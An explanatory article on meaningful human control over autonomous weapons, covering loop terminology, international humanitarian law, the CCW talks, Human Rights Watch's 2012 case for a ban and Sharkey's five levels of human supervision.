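# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: Sharkey's levels of supervision, the 2012 case for a ban, and their application to policing

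## Weapons that select their own targets, and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons range from old, crude devices, such as the sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it, to new ones, such as a drone that uses a camera and a trained neural network to search a road for vehicles. Since about 2012, governments, soldiers, lawyers and roboticists have argued over whether to ban these weapons, restrict them, or leave them to existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Much of the argument concerns the control a person must keep over the use of force, which campaigners call "meaningful human control". What that control requires is still in dispute.

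Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, is one of the best-known critics of these weapons and has chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group of academics. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses around the world, and the International Human Rights Clinic of Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on what it termed fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2012). In April 2013, Human Rights Watch became the first coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks such a ban by treaty. Human Rights Watch noted at the launch that several members had worked on the earlier bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.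 Maya Brehm, who wrote *Losing control of our humanity* with Sharkey, worked as a consultant for Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants new binding rules, but it differs from the campaign groups in having a mandate from states to promote and strengthen the law of war.

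The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the mechanism is much the same in a mine and in a drone. After activation, sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals in the surroundings. A fuse or a program compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A weapon can do this matching with artificial intelligence or with a device as simple as a pressure plate.

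A weapon is autonomous in this sense if it performs the two "critical functions", selecting a target and applying force to it, without human intervention. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has picked does not qualify. Neither does software that recommends targets to staff officers, even if they almost always follow its recommendations.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

In Sharkey's definition, which Human Rights Watch adopted, an automatic robot carries out a fixed series of steps in surroundings arranged to suit it. His example is a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it works in open, unstructured surroundings, and the program uses sensor readings to adjust the speed and direction of the motors. Roboticists use "autonomous" in this narrower sense, which does not involve intelligence or free will, rather than the everyday sense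 of making up one's own mind.

The US Department of Defense distinguished autonomous from automatic systems differently. Its roadmap for unmanned systems for 2011 to 2036, quoted in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), described autonomous systems as "self-directed toward a goal" and able to pursue it in unpredictable situations, whereas an automatic system cannot choose its goal or work out its own path. This definition attributes something like a purpose to the machine, which Sharkey's avoids, but the two would probably classify most machines the same way.

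Human Rights Watch classed guns that shoot down incoming missiles as automatic, and wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The ICRC counts many of the same guns, along with mines, as autonomous weapons because sensors trigger them. Whether autonomous weapons are already in use therefore depends partly on the definition, and comparing a source from 2012 with one from 2026 requires checking which definition each uses.

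### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes the person's part in the attack. The "loop" is the sequence from selecting a target to firing at it. Human Rights Watch used these three labels:

- A human is *in the loop* when the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command.
- A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
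- A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

Ordinary remotely piloted drones fit the first label, since a pilot on the ground both picks the target and fires. The usual labels refer only to the firing, but people also write the rules that a weapon's program follows. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* treats this as a separate "policy loop" in which one might also want human control.

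Israel's Iron Dome is an in-the-loop system. Its radar identifies short-range rockets and artillery shells up to 70 kilometres away, and a split second later the system recommends a response to an operator, who must decide at once whether to order it to fire. South Korea's SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot that the country installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, allows more deliberation. Its heat and motion sensors detect people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night and alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person through the robot before deciding whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch reported that the sentry could not fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's report that it had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision to fire.

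The US Navy's Phalanx, first installed on a ship in 1980, is closer to the other end. It searches for anti-ship missiles and threatening aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, and assesses whether it has made a kill. The Army sent its land version, the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), to bases in Iraq in 2005. An Army publication stated that a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter W. Singer, a writer on military robotics whom Human Rights Watch quotes, described the operator's role as a veto, with half a second to use it and few people willing to challenge the machine. By his account, the operator is at most on the loop. The labels cannot settle this disagreement because they are based on what the operator is permitted to do, not on whether there is time to do it.

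Human Rights Watch addressed this difficulty by defining a "fully autonomous weapon" as any out-of-the-loop weapon, or any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to matter. It gave the example of an American project for swarms of aircraft. In tests in August 2012, a single operator commanded a swarm with a laptop and a military radio, and many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft. Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016) replaced the loop labels with levels of supervisory control. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) listed five levels, from a human who deliberates before any attack to a program that attacks without human involvement.

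*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Reported launches of one model reached about 2,200 in September 2025 alone. The operator finds the target and locks on to it, then onboard computer vision follows it and completes the attack, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Molniya is therefore close to being an autonomous weapon, but it does not meet the ICRC's definition because a person chooses the target.

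Russia's V2U drone very probably selects its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and a commercial Nvidia computing module, which runs a neural network that searches for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity and selects among them. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems for a mobile network, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so an operator could not have called them off. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and the missing modem is the best evidence for it. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This is weaker evidence, because it happened before V2Us were found without modems, and the hardware does not rule out an operator's involvement. The evidence for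 Ukraine is weaker still. A drone developer has described a test of drones with full authority to select and kill, but according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapon.

The V2U is far from typical. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. An operator who can intervene supervises almost all of these weapons in real time; mines are the main exception. In August 2026, the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons were now being used in a wider range of environments, at greater risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).

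### The rules of international humanitarian law

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class. The general rules of international humanitarian law apply to them as they do to any other weapon, and states reaffirmed this in 2019.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. The status of people and objects can change quickly. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry is one only while it is carrying troops to the front. The principle also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that passes this test can still be used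 in an unlawful attack, for instance if a commander sets it to attack troop carriers on a road where civilian vehicles are likely to trigger it.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker judges this beforehand, using the information available at the time. If an aircraft has found an enemy leader in a city street and a school bus turns the corner, a strike that was lawful a minute earlier may no longer be lawful.

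*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians as far as feasible: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will do the least harm, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. For example, a commander choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to take the one that an operator can switch off in flight. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* distinguishes the "easy" proportionality problem of picking the munition that causes the least collateral damage from the "hard" one of deciding whether to use force at all. Lawyers would put most of the easy problem under precautions.

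*Military necessity* permits lethal force only to defeat the enemy, and it never excuses a breach of another rule. It does not permit shooting a wounded soldier who no longer poses a threat. No single treaty states the principle clearly, but Human Rights Watch considers it a cornerstone of the law, alongside distinction and proportionality. The ICRC's paper concentrates on precautions instead.

The *Martens Clause* dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and reappears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty applies, it protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". A government therefore cannot defend a new weapon just because no treaty mentions it. It is less certain how much the clause can forbid by itself. Human Rights Watch holds that a weapon may be unlawful under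 the clause even if it breaches no other rule.

Article 36 of the same protocol contains the *duty to review new weapons*. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts that it should review new weapons. What counts as new is debatable. When the United States armed the Predator surveillance drone with Hellfire missiles, its military lawyers reportedly saw no need for a new review because the drone and the missile had each passed one separately. ICRC guidance calls for a review whenever a modification alters a weapon's function, and the ICRC now applies this to software that keeps learning in ways that affect how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

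Autonomous weapons make all these rules harder to apply because of the time between activation and strike. A soldier firing a rifle judges the target he or she is about to hit, but a loitering drone may strike hours after launch, so the person who launches it has to judge targets that nobody has yet seen. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" begins at activation or only when the sensors find something, and whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC holds that each engagement of a person or object is an attack and that it begins at activation. On this reading, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. Not all governments read the existing rules so strictly.

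### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers. Supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol because it was adopted before armies had made much use of blinding lasers.

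The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal that everyone else supports. States that want stronger rules may then negotiate a separate treaty, and landmines are the standard example. The CCW parties restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states still considered the rules on antipersonnel mines too weak and banned these mines in a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join it.

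The CCW has a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, open to all the parties. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, 70 parties, a majority but short of a consensus, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations, and that the group got two more years to work on a text whose legal force is still undecided.

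## Human Rights Watch's 2012 case for a ban

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in its Arms Division who also taught at the Harvard clinic, wrote the 50-page report with two of the clinic's students. Others had already called for limits. According to a post that day on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2010 a norm against deploying autonomous weapons, and Article 36 suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch was the most influential organisation to have joined them by then.

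For its report, Human Rights Watch interviewed Sharkey by telephone in September 2012, exchanged emails with him, cited several of his papers and thanked him for a technical review. The report took from him its definition of an autonomous robot and some of its doubts about how well people supervised existing weapons and what machines would be able to do. Although Sharkey and Human Rights Watch agreed in 2012, their assessments of the technology were therefore not independent.

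### The argument in outline

As a chain of premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows:

1. Weapons that select and attack targets without effective human supervision could be feasible within 20 to 30 years, and armed forces have reasons to build them.
2. These weapons could not comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and they might contravene the Martens Clause.
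3. They would remove two restraints that do not come from the law: soldiers' compassion, and political leaders' fear of losing troops.
4. If they killed civilians unlawfully, there would be no fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible.
5. States that have invested in a weapon are harder to persuade to give it up.
6. States should therefore prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons by treaty before anyone has them.

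The first premise includes the word "effective" because Human Rights Watch's definition also covers weapons with too little supervision to matter, for instance because the operator has no time to override the computer. Without this part, a government could avoid the ban by putting an operator in front of a screen. Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, agreed that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

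Human Rights Watch left the question of how much supervision is enough to further study. Existing weapons show why this is hard to decide. The half-second veto that Singer described for the C-RAM gun hardly seems enough to count as supervision, yet Human Rights Watch treated the C-RAM as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons. It considered such guns automatic, and thought them less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions. So its judgement also depended on the type of target and the surroundings, although its definition refers only to supervision.

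### Whether a machine could obey the law of war

In the wars that the United States, Israel and European countries had been fighting, combatants often wore no uniform and blended in with civilians, so soldiers had to identify them by their conduct. Human Rights Watch thought that a machine's sensors might be inadequate for this, and that insurgents could easily trick the sensors by hiding their weapons. It considered judging people's intentions a more serious problem. In its example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could recognise her fear, see that the children were only playing, and hold fire. A fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and attack.

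Human Rights Watch adapted this example from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argued that a system without emotions could not use them to predict what people feel or do. The example shows that a lawful decision can depend on intention, but it is less convincing as evidence that only a being with emotions can recognise intention. A machine might learn from visual patterns to tell a toy from a rifle, or a game from an attack. How reliably it could do so in a war zone would have to be tested, and Human Rights Watch gave no test results for machines or soldiers.

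Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for hostile radar signals and destroys their source, could not distinguish an anti-aircraft system from a radar that the enemy had placed on a school. This objection does not depend on any theory of emotion. Even if the sensor worked perfectly, the attack could still be unlawful, because the signal carries no information about the building underneath.

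In Human Rights Watch's proportionality example, an autonomous aircraft must decide whether to attack an enemy leader in a city street when a school bus appears. The scene keeps changing, and programmers cannot anticipate every combination of circumstances. The aircraft would also have to weigh the military value of killing the leader, which depends on the leader and the moment in the war, against the number of civilians likely to die. Human Rights Watch held that no simple algorithm could make this judgement. It pointed out that courts and armed forces use the standard of a "reasonable military commander", and that the ICRC's commentary on the proportionality rule appeals to common sense and good faith.

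Thurnher accepted that machines might have trouble with proportionality. He suggested not using them against targets of opportunity, which appear unexpectedly, but thought they might suit attacks on high-value targets, where the law allows more collateral damage. Human Rights Watch replied that he had overlooked high-value targets who appear unexpectedly, such as the leader in the street.

Two technical solutions were under discussion at the time. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the law before the weapon could fire. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, hoped for "strong AI", machines with the general human ability to think abstractly and solve problems. Human Rights Watch answered that armies would probably field autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether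 strong AI was possible, and that even a machine that could reason well enough would lack mercy and an understanding of people. Sharkey wrote in an email that such technology would remain science fiction for at least the next 100 years, and maybe always.

AI has since advanced much faster than Sharkey expected, which weakens any argument that relies on his forecast. The prediction that militaries would field autonomous weapons without waiting for machines that can weigh civilian lives has held up better. If CSIS is right about the V2U, Russia has done so with a weapon that selects its own targets using a commercial computing module.

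Human Rights Watch illustrated military necessity with a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and must decide whether to fire again. The fallen intruder may have been knocked over by the blast, may be faking an injury, may be slightly wounded and easy to detain, or may be too badly hurt to pose a threat. Human Rights Watch expected the sentry to have difficulty telling these cases apart, and so to shoot some people unnecessarily. The example would fit equally well under distinction, since a soldier left defenceless by wounds is no longer a lawful target.

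Human Rights Watch also worried that governments could use military necessity to justify the weapons. Armin Krishnan, who wrote a book on killer robots, had predicted that once autonomous weapons were widespread and superior to all others, using them would become a military necessity. He concluded that they might need to be restricted or prohibited from the beginning. This concern is better understood as a point about arms races than about law, since military necessity does not excuse breaking the other rules.

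### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Human Rights Watch made a weaker claim about the Martens Clause, that autonomous weapons might contravene it because many people find the idea of machines deciding to kill shocking. As evidence, it cited a survey that Arkin had helped to conduct with funding from the US Army. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 responses collected online by October 2007. They asked respondents whether it was acceptable to take human life in open warfare and in covert operations, at home and abroad. On average, 68% accepted this for a human soldier, 56% for a robot under a soldier's control and 33% for an autonomous robot. Human Rights Watch cited the 56% who rejected it for an autonomous robot.

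The answers depended on the question. When Moshkina and Arkin asked about six military roles without mentioning killing, an average of 51% accepted an autonomous robot operating under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. Acceptance ranged from 85% for reconnaissance to 30% for crowd control, with direct combat at 40%.

The sample was not representative either. Most respondents had volunteered after seeing a notice, such as one in a robotics newsletter or a magazine. About 54% had experience of robotics research, and 89% were men. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the survey was more descriptive than quantitative but attributed this to the sample size, whereas Moshkina and Arkin were concerned about who had taken part. The large share of roboticists probably did not cause the opposition. Among the 116 respondents with no background in robotics, policymaking or the military, only 25%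 accepted killing by an autonomous robot, compared with 31% of the roboticists.

Later polls also gave mixed results. According to *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 67% of respondents to a 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics Institute supported a ban. In a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, however, opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% if the weapons protected US soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones.

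*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, using a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but only the United Kingdom's average, 3.89, was below the midpoint. The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition. People are clearly more uneasy about these weapons than about other military AI, but their unease does not amount to a public conscience that forbids them.

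The legal weight of a poll is also unclear. Human Rights Watch conceded that such evidence might not create binding law and asked only that states consider it when they review a weapon. In August 2018, it published a separate report on fully autonomous weapons and the Martens Clause (Human Rights Watch, 2018).

### Compassion and the cost of going to war

Two further arguments would apply even if a machine could obey every rule of war. The first is that machines lack compassion. Human Rights Watch imagined a child pointing a gun at a robot. Shooting the child might be lawful, and the robot might do it. A human soldier might think of their own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or advance another way. Soldiers sometimes show more restraint than the law requires, and a machine that did only what the law requires would remove this protection. For the same reason, a ruler could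 use such machines against a population that human troops might refuse to attack.

Supporters of autonomous weapons had pointed out that robots feel no fear or rage, emotions that lead some soldiers to attack civilians. Human Rights Watch granted that this point had some merit. Its case then depends on whether compassion prevents more civilian deaths than fear and anger cause. Human Rights Watch did not try to measure either effect, and relied on historians, ethicists and soldiers who regard the reluctance to kill as a powerful restraint. The argument from compassion is also strongest for fighting at close range. An artillery crew firing at a map reference never sees the civilians it might hit, so replacing it with a machine would remove much less compassion than replacing an infantry patrol.

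The second argument is that robots would make it easier to start wars. Leaders who expect no casualties among their own troops may be less reluctant to use force, and civilians in the war zone would then suffer more of the harm. Human Rights Watch cited Singer and other military experts who believed that drones had already had this effect. The UK Ministry of Defence had also called for a debate on unmanned weapons to avoid making war more likely. The survey by Moshkina and Arkin, which measured expectations rather than outcomes, found that 69% of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start and only 5% thought they would make them harder to start.

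However, the argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones, which keep the pilot just as safe and which the proposed ban would have allowed. It can support a ban on autonomous weapons in particular only if autonomy makes the problem worse. It plausibly does, since an air force that needs a pilot for every drone is limited by its number of pilots, while an autonomous fleet would not be. Human Rights Watch mentioned that militaries value robotic weapons because they need fewer people, but did not connect this to the likelihood of war.

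### What the report asked for

Human Rights Watch made three recommendations to all states:

- Prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international treaty.
- Adopt national laws and policies with the same prohibition, which could take effect before a treaty existed.
- Review any technology or component that could lead to such weapons, from the start of development through testing, and publish the conclusions.

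Human Rights Watch asked roboticists to establish a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons, so that they would consider the legal and ethical problems at every stage. Academic and scientific associations could draft the code, and Human Rights Watch named synthetic biology and nanotechnology as fields that already had codes covering military uses.

The reviews go further than the existing duty to review new weapons, because Human Rights Watch wanted states to start with technology that nobody had yet turned into a weapon. It argued that governments become more reluctant to give up a weapon late in its development. It said the reviews were meant to block unlawful weapons, not all work in robotics.

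### Predictions and principles

Many of the premises are predictions, so events can show whether autonomous weapons are feasible, whether they mistake civilians for fighters, whether leaders with robotic armies go to war more readily, and whether states refuse to give up weapons they have paid for. The prediction about feasibility seems to have come true early, since the V2Us without modems appeared 13 years after *Losing Humanity*, rather than 20 or 30.

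Other premises are principles: that a human should decide whether to kill, that mercy beyond what the law requires is worth preserving, and that someone must answer for an unlawful death. Better sensors or software cannot refute these principles, but may change how much they matter in practice.

Human Rights Watch's central legal premise, that fully autonomous weapons would need "human qualities that they inherently lack", can be read in two ways. If the law requires only that attacks spare the people it protects, the premise is a prediction that machines will keep making mistakes. But if the law requires a human to make the judgment, even a machine that makes no mistakes would violate it. Human Rights Watch did not clearly separate these readings. Its examples are about machines that make mistakes, but it also maintained that a machine with human-level reason would still fall short.

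If the premise is a prediction, it does not lead directly to a ban. Existing law already prohibits a commander from using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants in the circumstances of the attack. If a machine fails in a city, that is a reason to keep it out of cities, or to impose a moratorium until tests show that it works. A permanent ban on development is justified only if the failures will also last and will occur nearly everywhere armies want to use the weapons. The examples in *Losing Humanity* do not establish this, because they involve towns or encounters with individual people and are little guide to how a weapon would perform against warships in the open sea.

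The claim that states do not give up weapons they have invested in can partly close this gap. Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch's Arms Division director, said at the launch that governments had to halt work on these weapons "before they show up in national arsenals", according to the organization's press release. If he was right, better evidence could arrive too late to be useful. Someone unsure whether the machines will fail could then still support an early ban if the harm from failure would be large and the military benefit lost would be small. Human Rights Watch said much more about the harm than about the benefit.

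An argument for a ban needs fewer predictions if it rests on a principle. Someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a human being does not need to know how accurate the machine is, and forecasts matter only for the timing of the ban. But the argument gives governments that do not share the principle no reason to support a ban, and the principle does not obviously cover weapons that attack only missiles or empty vehicles.

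### From a total ban to prohibitions and regulations

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 by calling on states to outlaw fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built or used them. The next month, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, proposed national moratoria, a milder measure. In November, 117 states parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts.

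The wording of the demand then changed. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) described fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement". By March 2019 the phrase was "without meaningful human control". Wareham (2019), in *Statement on Options for Future Work*, told the CCW parties on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that a treaty should prohibit such systems and also place a general duty on states to keep force under meaningful human control. This duty applies to weapons that are not banned, so it calls for rules on how to use them. In August 2019, the campaign said that meaningful human control required both prohibitions and "positive obligations", meaning things that states must actively do.

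The campaign distributed a full proposal in November 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) covers every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor inputs, but restricts only some of them. Docherty, who had written *Losing Humanity*, led the work at the Harvard clinic and answered questions about the proposal in a companion paper. As Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, explained, the treaty would sort these weapons as follows:

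| Type of weapon | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, such as those whose machine learning makes them too complex for users to understand | Prohibited |
| Weapons that select and engage people as targets, even under meaningful human control | Prohibited |
| All other weapons that select and engage targets | Regulated, for instance by requiring operators to understand the weapon, by setting minimum standards of reliability, or by limiting where and for how long it operates |

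Docherty thought the treaty was unlikely to restrict Iron Dome or the Phalanx. These systems operate within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. She rejected the objection that regulation would weaken the ban, arguing that the positive obligations create no exceptions to it. They apply to weapons that are acceptable in themselves but that someone could use without meaningful control, for example by leaving them active over too large an area.

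The proposal would not ban every weapon that is autonomous in the ICRC's broad sense. *Losing Humanity* had not asked for that either, since it did not count missile-defence guns as fully autonomous. But the proposal goes further than the 2012 demand by outlawing autonomous weapons that target people, even if a human supervises them well. Docherty justified this by arguing that killing people on the basis of data such as weight, heat or sound violates human dignity. Because this is an objection of principle, it would still apply if the machines improved.

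Many governments held similar views. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) found that the states that favoured new law at a CCW meeting in September 2020 generally called for a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The CCW group's draft text now has that structure, but in January 2026 Human Rights Watch objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. It asked for two more prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It was willing to accept the draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", instead of the campaign's.

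## Sharkey's five levels of human supervision

Human Rights Watch left open how much human supervision of a weapon is enough, and Sharkey's five levels are an attempt to answer that. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, Sharkey (2011) had already objected to assurances that a person would stay somewhere "in the loop". He quoted a US Air Force plan that moved people "on the loop", and he expected their role to shrink to sending out a swarm of robots and possibly calling it off, if they still had a radio or satellite link.

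Sharkey had published the levels by February 2014. In his 2016 chapter *Staying in the loop*, he presented them as a way to describe weapons by how people control them rather than by how autonomous they are. He argued that this would make it easier to see who commands a weapon and who is responsible for what it does.

### The engineering scale behind the levels

Sharkey adapted the levels from research on supervisory control, in which a machine does a task while a person oversees it and may approve, veto or stop its actions. In the 1970s, engineers studied this arrangement for work on the seabed. Divers were nearing their safe depth limit, remotely controlled arms were slow and clumsy, and nobody could build a robot to do varied repairs alone. As a compromise, a computer would do part of the job while a person watched. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could record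 the movements for unscrewing a nut and putting it in a box, have a mechanical arm repeat them at the press of a button, and take back control by pulling on a stick.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, graded the possible ways of dividing such work. Their scale has ten levels:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
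2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
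8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job, and its program determines whether to report.
10. The computer's program determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Sharkey's version is shorter, mainly because a single level replaces the last four, which differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That information helps someone salvaging a wreck, who can correct a mistake on the next dive, but it comes too late for anyone a weapon has killed. Sharkey's veto level also allows less time than Sheridan and Verplank's, which gave the person plenty. A revised scale that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000 had already changed this to a "restricted time to veto", the phrase Sharkey uses.

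The engineers' scale does not rule out any level, and the best one depends on the job. Sharkey added judgments about which levels are acceptable and based them on psychology.

### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

For the 2018 guideline, Sharkey drew on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits practised tasks such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis, while deliberative reasoning is slow and takes attention and memory, as when a diplomat makes a difficult decision. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it by stopping to think, but stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts deliberation.

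Sharkey describes four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that affect how people judge targets. People settle on one interpretation immediately and without doubt, so they treat a possible legitimate target as a certain one. They invent causes and intentions to connect the fragments they see. For example, an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck might conclude that they are loading rifles. People also readily believe a suggestion and then select information that confirms it. They build a story from the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing. A man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

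The readiness to believe suggestions leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and not look for evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) defines the term more broadly, as over-reliance on an automated system, and applies it to organisations as well as individuals. An operator may disregard contradictory evidence already on the screen, or may never look for any. Extra time could be enough to correct the first failure, but correcting the second also requires a source of information other than the computer that made the suggestion.

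Sharkey's examples illustrate how people make mistakes but don't measure how often, and a soldier with a rifle and no computer could make the same mistakes about the rakes and the wolf. Arkin used similar psychology to argue for autonomous weapons. At an expert meeting in Geneva in March 2014, he said that people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, a failing often blamed for the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that robots need not have this failing. Sharkey told the same meeting that human failure at a task does not mean a machine would do better. People may fail because they have to work in a way that does not suit human psychology.

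He therefore wanted people and computers each to do what they do well. Computers would search large amounts of data, calculate and respond quickly, while people would deliberate, apply their experience to new situations and perceive patterns. Part of this list soon became outdated. Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports a talk by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Scharre said that in 2014 technical experts had not expected machines to be good at recognising objects, but four years later machines could do it. Such advances affect the levels less because the levels depend mostly on how people reason.

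### One suspected target at five levels

The 2018 guideline contains these levels and verdicts:

| Level | Division of work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Could be acceptable, if the human demonstrably deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
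| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Suppose a surveillance drone films four men at a farm at dusk, lifting long, thin objects onto a lorry. They are farm workers loading rakes, but the picture is grainy and fighters have been using a nearby road.

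At level 1, the computer shows the video without suggesting anything. The commander has to work out what the men are doing, and has time to send the drone round for another angle and ask who lives at the farm. The new angle shows more tools against a barn wall, so the commander leaves the lorry alone. Deliberation does not guarantee this result, because a careful commander might still mistake the rakes for rifles if the other tools were inside the barn.

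At level 2, the screen lists the lorry, a parked armoured vehicle and a house with a large aerial. The operator may compare them carefully without asking whether any of them is a lawful target. According to Digital Watch, Sharkey said in an April 2018 talk that people choose one of the alternatives because they believe one must be right. He also warned in the guideline that operators tend to accept the top item in a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. Sharkey and Brehm wanted the operator to be able to judge whether any of the suggestions was permissible, and then to pick the one likely to cause the least civilian harm.

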